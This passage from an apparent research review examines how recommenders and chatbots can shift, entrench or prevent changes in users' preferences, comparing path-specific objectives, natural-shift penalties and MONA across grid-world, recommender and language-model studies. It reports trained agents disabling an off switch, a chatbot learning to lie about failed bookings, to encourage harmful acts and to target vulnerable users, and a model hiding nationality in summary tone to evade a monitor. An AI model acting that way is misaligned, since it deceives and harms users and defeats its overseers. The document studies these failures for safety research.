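Bob and Diana might differ in what each of them wants to become. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no direct way to express this. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, had already made the same omission their main objection to earlier remedies. They argue that causal analysis alone is not enough, and they criticize the redesigned recommender, the 2022 penalty on preference shifts and the path-specific objective because none of them distinguishes a shift that the user welcomes from one that she does not.

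A meta-preference is a preference about another preference, as when someone enjoys a film and wishes she didn't. It can also concern future preferences, as when someone dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender can wrong such a person by keeping her as she is, since it may trap her in a preference she wants to lose. People also care about how they change. Someone may be glad to change her mind through study but object if another party deliberately changes it for her.

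This criticism is only partly right about the path-specific objective, which still lets a recommender change people's preferences as a side effect, including in ways they welcome. But the agent gets no reward for helping a user who wants to change. Suppose the user in the three-action example would like to adopt the new view, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 if she actually does. With N as the default again, the totals are 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4 for N, 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.1 for E and 2.8 + 0.95 = 3.75 for P. The assistant now pushes the new view, because the designer has deliberately restored an incentive to influence her. If she wants to reach the new view through her own reading, the designer could withhold the bonus when the assistant pushes. P's total then falls to 2.8, and the assistant acts neutrally.

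The designer still has to find out what the user wants. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn her how an item might change her and ask for her consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell her what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her reject it. They concede that a recommender might change her meta-preferences to get her consent. In our example, the assistant would gain from persuading her that she wants the new view. The designer could remove that incentive by making her meta-preference part of the delicate state, but would then need an imputed value for it too. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, which would make a fixed state easier to defend here. They note, however, that an experience such as chronic illness can change meta-preferences.

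Asking people what they want can also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks about it. In one experiment, people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of mortality. Other studies find that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they were unsure to begin with. A user wavering between two views might therefore settle on one by answering a question about which she wants to hold.

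Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems shape preferences over time, and that the resulting changes should be ones people endorse on reflection. If they are right that preferences form through interaction, a better simulation cannot by itself establish the natural shift, because how the user's view would have developed depends on which interactions the designer counts as normal. Their proposal still requires someone to decide what counts as endorsement on reflection.

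Inferring what people want from their behaviour is no easier. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide deliberately whether to engage with an item but impulsively how long to stay. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in songs by a favourite singer. If she listens to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for five, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will recommend the singer unless she refuses those songs more than half the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

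Shirali proves that only users who plan far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. The others end up serving the algorithm's goal. If users can signal disinterest with a little extra effort, such as an extra click, they don't need to plan as far ahead. This suggests that a designer who wants to know whether a user would like to move on from an old view should give her a separate way to say so, because values inferred from her clicks may reflect what she finds hard to resist.

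Preferences also may not be the right thing to consult. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which Ashton and Franklin co-wrote, lists the idea that preferences adequately represent human values among the assumptions of current practice. Relying on meta-preferences keeps that assumption, because they are preferences too.

### Adding a penalty to the path-specific objective

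With N as the default, adding the path-specific objective to a natural-shift penalty lowered the λ needed for neutral behaviour from 2.4 to 0.4, though this reduction is specific to the example.

Combining the two methods can also require a heavier penalty than using the penalty alone. Now suppose the new view earns 3 later and the old one earns 1, and users enjoy agreement so much that E earns 2.2 immediately.

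| Action | Ordinary total | Path-specific total | Penalty for each unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| E, confirm the old view | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| P, push the new view | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.35 |

With the penalty alone, λ has to be above 2 to stop the assistant from pushing and make N the best action. With the path-specific objective added, λ has to be above 2.4. The ordinary assistant had a reason not to confirm the old view, because it got more reward from users who changed their minds. The path-specific objective removes that reason along with the incentive to push, so the penalty has to offset the full incentive to confirm the old view.

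A confirming default causes the same problem for the combination as a wrong estimate of the natural shift. If E is the default in the original example, the combined totals are 3.8 − 0.5λ for N and 4.0 for E, so no value of λ makes the assistant act neutrally. A designer who doubts the default therefore has a reason to leave out the penalty.

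## Simulation experiments: grid worlds and recommender systems

A simulation can show that an agent prevented a change only if something would have changed without the agent and the researchers compare the outcome with that natural change. If they compare it with the starting state instead, an agent that keeps everything the same gets a perfect score. Not all of the founding experiments on the two remedies, from 2018 to 2022, meet both conditions.

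### Sushi, vases and an off switch

The sushi restaurant described earlier is a grid world, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. After each move, the belt carries the dish one square closer to the customer. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route to the goal leaves the dish alone, and another route of the same length takes it off the belt.

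They trained agents with each combination of the three baselines and three distance measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state. Attainable utility is the average change in how much reward the agent could earn if it had other goals. They repeated each run 20 times and scaled the results so that 0 meant removing the dish and 1 meant the best possible behaviour.

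An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both routes earn it the same reward, so it sometimes removed the dish by chance. Penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility made the agent's behaviour worse when measured from the starting state, lowering the score to 0. When the baseline was inaction or stepwise inaction, the score was close to 1.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty, so a badly chosen weight can't explain the failure. When both routes earn the same reward, even a tiny penalty for letting the customer eat makes the agent prefer the route that prevents it. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a starting-state penalty of any size creates an incentive for interference.

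The unreachability penalty avoided interference even when measured against the starting state, but only because it had no effect on the agent's choices. No action can restore the starting state, so every action receives the maximum penalty. A similar penalty on changes to a person's mind would also stop discouraging anything once she remembered a conversation, because no action could return her mind to exactly its starting state.

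In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it breaks. Several penalties scored 0 under the inaction baseline because the agent collected the points and then put the vase back, a behavior called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented this. Penalties measured from the starting state also did well, although two of the three had failed in the restaurant. These penalties give the agent a reason to stop the belt from changing things, which is the task in the Vase world but interference in the restaurant.

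Krakovna and colleagues also tested a world in which the agent will be shut off before it reaches its goal unless it disables a switch. Using the inaction baseline was not enough to prevent the agent from disabling it. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains as well. The likely reason is that an agent that stays on has more options than one that has shut down, so there is no loss to penalize even though the agent has prevented an event that would have happened by default.

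This suggests that a penalty on belief change can have the right baseline and still miss cases where the agent prevents a change, if it counts only lost options. But counting gained options too can make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. The result did not hold in a similar world where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### The future-task experiments

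In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues changed the restaurant so that the route that removes the dish is longer than the one that doesn't, which means an agent that interferes gets its reward later. They compared agents with no extra reward, agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, and agents rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable. The future-task agents had either a baseline policy of doing nothing or no baseline policy.

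Three other worlds were used to test for ordinary side effects. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the agent has to push a box aside and may push it into a corner, where the agent can't get it back out. In the last, the agent collects two coins and may leave boxes stuck along the way. The table gives the average number of harmful acts per episode after training.

| Extra reward | Dish removed | Vase broken | Box cornered | Boxes stuck, two coins |
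|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact agent removed the dish in every episode without the baseline policy, even though this meant a longer walk, and in none with it. For the approximate agents, which use a small neural network to estimate which tasks are achievable, the baseline policy cut interference from 64 dishes per hundred episodes to 5. It made no difference to the other side effects, which is unsurprising because nothing in those worlds changes while the agent does nothing.

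These are the clearest results on prevented change from the founding experiments. The customer would have eaten if the agent had done nothing, and the researchers counted how often the agent stopped him. The approximate version is also a small test of an agent that has to learn what happens by default. It relied on its own experience of standing still, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where it had never tried this. Krakovna and colleagues report that this worked about as well as an exact model of inaction.

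That assumption is less likely to be harmless for people. The belt moves the same way every time, so an agent that has stood still a few times knows nearly everything about it. Grid worlds also have an obvious do-nothing action. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that for a driver on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent with that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

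### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objective in a world of similar size. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too long and earns a reward of only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the way.

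Farquhar and colleagues judge the result by a corrected return, which subtracts 11 points for barging. This return represents what the designers really want, and the agents never observe it.

| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with occasional random actions | Depends on where the person is | 1.43 | 0.9 |

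The path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, barging doesn't open the short route, so the agent has no incentive to barge.

The last agent in the table takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. The two returns differ by 0.53, which at 11 points per barge implies about one accident every twenty episodes. After an accident, the agent takes the short way, because the person is already in the river. An agent that still assumed the person was in the original position would take the long way, which would help nobody. Imputing the current state instead of the initial one avoids this useless detour.

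However, the experiment tests only whether the agent pushes the person. The person moves only when pushed, and no action can move them back, so the agent has no chance to prevent a change.

In a hypothetical reversed version, a person is holding open a gate on the short path and will leave before the agent arrives unless it first blocks her way out. A standard agent would block her and collect 10. A penalty on her distance from her starting position would give it another reason to block her. A path-specific agent that imputed her natural movements would assume that she leaves whether or not it blocks her, so it would gain nothing by blocking her and would take the long way. The theory predicts this result, but Farquhar and colleagues ran only the pushing version.

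### A news site whose readers change

For a test closer to real assistants, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The site was built to study how a learning system can improve its results by changing its own inputs. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning about its readers, but also by making them more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict.

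The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a user, choosing loyal types more often. The recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something according to her interests. Two quantities then change:

- Her type's loyalty to the site rises by 0.03 × its interest in the top article.
- Her type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003.

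The simulation then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means a gain in one interest reduces the others. For example, a type that starts equally interested in everything has an interest of about 0.32 in each kind of article. After the recommender has shown it one kind 100 times, its interest in that kind is about 0.56 and its interest in each of the others is about 0.28.

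The recommender is a neural network that learns to predict the next click and does not plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender may be among the most accurate because its users have become predictable, so the selection can favour influence even though no recommender plans for it.

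Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of users usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. A site's audience can narrow this way without any user changing her mind, because the other types stop visiting. Population-based training increased drift only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, and below that level it caused less drift than ordinary training.

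In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They say the first is often preferable because nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Their simulation can't test this because users' interests change only when the recommender shows them something, so there are no independent arguments or evidence for them to respond to.

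### Rotating recommenders between sites

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping. They run many copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step, so that the learner doesn't benefit from the changes it has made.

The first experiment used a simpler problem, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents with ordinary training almost never did. Adding population-based training made many of them cooperate. Q-learning also led to cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, but only from specially chosen starting conditions. Training an agent to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, so this approach may not protect users' beliefs.

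Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings, but on the news site it had no clear effect on drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because the copies of the site become too different from one another. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to a copy it has influenced before, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it.

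### The path-specific recommender

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as the delicate state and users' loyalty as part of the robust state, so a recommender may try to win loyal readers by serving them well, but it should not try to change what they like. They kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 copies of the site, and ran each version for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

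They changed the score that decides which recommenders population-based training copies. Instead of users' actual interests, the score used one of three imputed values:

- Fixed state: each type's interests at the start.
- Policy baseline: the interests each type would have developed if the site had chosen articles at random.
- State baseline: interests that follow a simple rule, under which each type's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

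All three versions reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, compared with no intervention. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which kept drift low, but the recommenders later became more accurate and caused more drift.

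Even recommendations chosen at random caused some drift, because users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those interests faster. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive does not make this site safe, because users' interests there are not stable.

The experiment supports the claim that the path-specific objective reduces pushing with little downside. It provides much less evidence about holding, because Farquhar and colleagues measured success by the cosine distance between each type's current and starting interests. This distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge, so a recommender that prevented every change would score a perfect 0.

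This can happen even under the site's own rules. Suppose a type of user starts out interested in only one topic. If the recommender shows it only that topic, rescaling returns its interests to where they started, so the distance stays at 0 and, by this measure, the recommender has done no harm. If the site instead showed 1,000 random articles, the type would develop other interests and end up at a distance of about 0.24, which is a considerable change.

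A comparison with the random run would show the difference. Farquhar and colleagues already simulate that run for the policy baseline, but use it to train the recommender, not to judge the result. They acknowledge that they have no corrected return for this experiment because they don't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

The site can't represent entrenchment either. How far an article moves a type depends on the type's current interests, not on how long it has held them or how many articles have confirmed them.

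### A penalty built from safe shifts

The simulated users in the recommender paper by Carroll and colleagues do have a natural shift. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and she tends to move towards preferences that she expects the site to satisfy, while giving some weight to what she likes now. Users in some regions of the circle choose more predictably, which makes them more rewarding to serve. With random recommendations, users drift one way and stay fairly spread out. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drives them the other way, into one small region.

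Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and penalize the recommender for departing from them. They do not try to say which changes are good. One safe shift is no change from a user's starting preferences. Another is the natural shift, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all available content without a recommender choosing for her. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues approximate this shift with random recommendations.

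They measure distance by engagement. If x is the item a user picks, u her actual preferences and s her preferences under a safe shift, the distance at each step is

(engagement with x given u) − (engagement with x given s)

The distance is large when she enjoys something she would not have enjoyed under the safe shift. Training then maximizes an equally weighted sum of three scores: her engagement as she is, as she was at the start, and as she would have become naturally.

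Carroll and colleagues collected 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each and used 7,500 to train a model of how users choose and change. But for the main comparison, they gave the recommenders access to the simulated users themselves instead of this model. The table shows total engagement over an interaction, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. "Short-sighted" recommenders optimize only for the current step.

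| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the reinforcement learning recommender achieves the highest engagement by changing users' preferences to match what it shows them. Judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing from this content, and judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally, they would have disliked it. The penalty reverses both results. It also lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a little below that of the short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent.

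This experiment provides evidence about prevented change because it includes the natural-shift score. A recommender that kept users' preferences fixed would score well on their starting preferences and badly on the preferences they would have developed naturally. The penalized recommender scores well on both, but better on the starting preferences. Its content also suits users' starting preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

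This could mean that the recommender keeps some users' preferences from changing as much as they naturally would, and the objective does give it an incentive to do so. Suppose a user's preferences would naturally turn by 70 degrees, engagement is the cosine of the angle between content and preferences, and the recommender always shows the content she currently likes best.

| Outcome | Current | Starting | Natural | Sum |
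|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays where she was | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.34 |
| She turns halfway | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.64 |
| She turns the full 70 degrees | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.34 |

The objective scores preventing the whole shift and allowing all of it equally, and it is highest when the recommender prevents half. Without the starting-preferences term, allowing the whole shift would score highest. Carroll and colleagues warned that this term alone would keep users static, and they combine it with the others to hedge between imperfect standards. In this example, hedging only halves the interference. They trained with all the terms together, so their scores don't show how much each one contributed.

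### Estimating the natural shift from data

A real designer would not have access to users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with their learned model. The model had not been trained on any data from a purely random recommender, but it predicted changes in a population under such a recommender that looked much like the true result. A penalized recommender trained entirely on the model scored 4.43 when measured by users' true natural-shift preferences, close to the 4.57 scored by the one trained on the true users.

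The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It gave the unpenalized reinforcement learner a natural-shift score of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but an auditor who looked only at the unpenalized one would have concluded that its content suited the preferences users would have developed naturally. Carroll and colleagues also gave the model information that real designers lack, namely how users' choices depend on their preferences.

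They also consider users whom an earlier recommender has influenced. A forecast that starts from such a user's present preferences treats that influence as natural. They propose inferring her original preferences from her later choices and then simulating her whole history under a different recommender. This could help correct a baseline that an earlier system has distorted, if her choices still carry enough information about her original preferences.

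### Influence without the incentive

Carroll and colleagues object that recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways even when their designers stop them from reasoning about manipulation. They direct this objection at both Krueger and colleagues' work and the path-specific objective. For example, Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender gains nothing from preparing users for later steps, but it still moved them in the same direction as the reinforcement learner did, though less far.

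The objection is sound, and Farquhar and colleagues' random recommender also supports it. But the short-sighted recommender does not test the path-specific objective, which still allows planning. Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulation so that reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and they caution that this will not happen in every real setting.

### Simulations since 2025

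More recent work uses real data in its simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories. They simulated two years of shopping, retrained the recommender as new purchases came in, and varied how often shoppers followed its suggestions, from never to always. The runs in which shoppers never follow its suggestions show what would happen without its influence, a comparison missing from the path-specific recommender test.

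Individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly as they followed the recommender more, with a measure of inequality falling by 11 to 35 percent. Yet for most of the recommenders, purchases across the whole population became more concentrated. The average similarity between shoppers rose by up to 110 percent with LightGCN, which came to suggest only the 20 most popular categories, and fell by up to 33 percent with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender. Purchases can therefore become more even for each shopper while becoming more concentrated across the population, and a designer who measured only one of these changes could miss the other.

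Barlacchi and colleagues test neither remedy, and their simulated shoppers have purchase histories but no beliefs that could become firmer. A limited search for simulations from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared the two remedies or measured entrenchment under either. The model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* represents how sure people are, but it has no agent that gains from their beliefs, so it can't be used to test a remedy for the incentive to influence them.

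Carroll and colleagues' simulated users would be a reasonable starting point because their preferences change even without a recommender's influence. Researchers could train a path-specific recommender and a penalized one on the same users and judge both by natural-shift preferences. To measure entrenchment, they would also need to give users a confidence level that rises with confirming material. At the end of the run, they could replace each recommender with random content and record how much its users' preferences still change.

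## Evidence from language models and the people who use them

The case for path-specific objectives rests on two assumptions that experiments with language models and people can test. The first is that a trained system will learn to influence a person's beliefs when that earns it more reward. The second, called stability, is that an assistant with nothing to gain by influencing people's beliefs is unlikely to make those beliefs worse.

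### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, until the ratings stopped improving.

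The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost every conversation. Within a few rounds it began to learn harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- Therapy: users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave better ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Politics: the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a user's question implied, however extreme.
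- Booking: the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt that they wanted the trip.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they tried it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

The advice setting is the clearest case of a chatbot gaining by influencing a person's mind, because its first reply affects the user's decision, which affects the later rating. A path-specific objective that treated her decision as the delicate state would remove that gain. It would not help in the politics setting, where the conversation lasts one turn and the reward comes from an opinion the user already holds. If the objective assumes that she keeps that opinion, a reply that agrees with it still gets the better rating.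 The assistant in the running example earned the same kind of reward, 0.2, by confirming the old view.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two steps. Their results are strong evidence that models learn to exploit ratings, but much weaker evidence that models learn to shape a user's beliefs in preparation for later steps of a long conversation.

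In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. If a real assistant learned to single out users who were about to change their minds, an average over all users could also fail to reveal it.

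The researchers tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to the training data, but this had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot then talked users out of booking instead of lying to them.

The experiment is much better at measuring changes the chatbot causes than changes it prevents. In the advice setting, Williams and colleagues compare how often users take the harmful action before and after the chatbot's training. The same comparison could detect a prevented change if users would give up a bad habit after talking to the original chatbot but not after talking to the trained one. But the therapy setting, which is closest to this case, has one-turn conversations and doesn't model whether users would have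 dropped their harmful wishes.

The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the results matter more if real users reward similar behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined feedback from users of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. These conversations received a thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation. This suggests that training on such ratings could reward behaviour that distorts users' beliefs, although it doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs.

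### Cutting off rewards from later steps

The training method in *MONA* leaves out later rewards, so it would remove the incentive in the advice setting. If each reply is one step, the chatbot gets no credit for a better rating that follows the user's decision. An approval score replaces the later rewards and reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be.

The researchers tested this on a language model that assessed loan applications in two steps. The model first summarized the application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a second model penalized any mention of it in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for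 a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality on the application had little effect on the model's performance.

The biased summary earned more reward only because it changed a later judgement. In a conversation, an early message might earn more reward in the same way, by changing how a user rates a later message. The summary case did not involve any user's beliefs, however.

In another version, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the decision. The hidden signals returned because a biased summary led the frozen copy to make decisions that scored better. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by basing approval on how users felt a week later. The path-specific objective avoids a similar problem by requiring that the imputed value not depend on the agent's action.

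*MONA* states that the method cannot solve sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. The agent also has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If the user is the rater, the agent has an incentive to influence the user's beliefs.

To compare the two methods, we change the running example. The user now rates the reply after making up her mind, and adds 1 to her rating if she still holds the old view. Approval is the same for every action, so we leave it out of the table. For the path-specific objective, we again assume a 0.6 chance that she changes her mind.

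| Action | Rating apart from her view | Chance of change | MONA total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, act neutrally | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| E, confirm the old view | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| P, push the new view | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

Under MONA, E scores 0.7 higher than N, and 0.5 of that comes from keeping her on the old view. The path-specific objective removes this 0.5 but leaves the other 0.2, which comes from her enjoying agreement. An overseer could correct either result by giving E a low enough approval score, but would have to recognize what was wrong with E.

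The result also depends on what counts as a step. If a developer treats a whole conversation as one step, MONA still leaves the agent an incentive to influence the user's beliefs early on to earn a better rating at the end. A path-specific objective would remove that incentive too, provided the designer could estimate what the user would have believed without the agent's influence.

*MONA* describes the recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions as a special case of its method, in which the only reward is a prediction made in advance and none comes from the environment. But a limited search found no study that applies a path-specific or other counterfactual objective to a language model's effect on its users' beliefs. One obstacle may be that a chatbot's reward often comes from a model that reads the transcript, which contains the chatbot's earlier messages and the user's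 reactions to them, and therefore information about her changed view. To impute her original view, a developer would also have to rewrite her side of the conversation. Otherwise, the rating model could infer her new view from the rest of the transcript. The sword example has the same proxy problem, with the player's memory as the proxy instead of the transcript.

### Persuasion and stability

People's beliefs can be easy to influence deliberately but still stable when nobody is trying to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that deliberate influence works. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted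 14 minutes.

Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation about a neutral topic, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, so the advantage probably came from giving people more information.

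This supports Farquhar and colleagues' decision to treat political views as manipulable. But Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so their experiments don't test what happens when it has no motive to do so. The researchers also measured only how far the AI could move people towards a position, and did not ask it to keep people's views unchanged.

### Do agreeable assistants hold beliefs in place?

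Experiments on agreeable chatbots come closer to testing stability, though imperfectly, because developers have often trained these chatbots partly on human ratings, which may be why they are agreeable. The experiments still show how a chatbot's agreement affects people, whatever its cause.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, talk to an ordinary one, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

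The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people with opposite initial leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than in the group without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

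This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, but here the extra confidence may be justified.

The sycophantic version had a weaker effect, and the final gap was not significantly different from the gap in the group without a chatbot. It therefore held views in place compared with the ordinary chatbot, which left people further from their initial leanings, but not compared with no conversation.

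The group without a chatbot also shows the natural shift only over a short period, because its members decided soon after stating their leanings. Outside an experiment, someone who didn't ask a chatbot might ask a friend or read an article, which could change her mind more than the chatbot would. The experiment would not detect a change that the chatbot prevented by replacing these sources.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a different comparison and found that an ordinary chatbot did keep people from learning a rule. In their study, 557 participants tried to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a participant might guess that each number had to be two more than the last. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence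 in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them new examples between rounds.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

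About 24 fewer people in every hundred found the rule with the ordinary chatbot than with random examples. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic.

This outcome does capture cases where people failed to change their beliefs, but only when the missing change was to the correct answer. A participant who moved from one wrong rule to another counts the same as one who never changed rules. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have done better on their own. Dropout was highest among participants who saw random examples, 16 percent of whom gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming examples.

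Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically how an assistant can make people surer without making them any more accurate. Suppose a person has seen some evidence d₀ and picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot then shows her an example d₁ that it drew by assuming her hypothesis was true. If she takes it for independent evidence and updates correctly, then for every hypothesis h,

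average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

On average, such people would be no closer to the truth than before, but each would tend to become more confident in the hypothesis she had stated.

For example, suppose users think views A and B are equally likely, and half of them state each one. Some kind of evidence has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. After one example from the chatbot, users believe the view they stated with an average probability of 0.68, whether it was A or B. The average belief in A across all users is still 0.5, so an auditor who looked only at that average would see no effect. After three confirming examples in a row, a user would consider her view 64 times as likely as the other, and would need three equally strong examples against it to return to even odds. The chatbot would then have entrenched her belief even if its reward did not depend on what she believes.

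The two experiments' results differ partly because the chatbot could offer facts and counterarguments along with its agreement in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, while it mostly contributed examples in the number game. The experiments also used different baselines. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared the ordinary chatbot with an adviser who gave balanced arguments, they might also have found that the chatbot kept some people from changing their beliefs.

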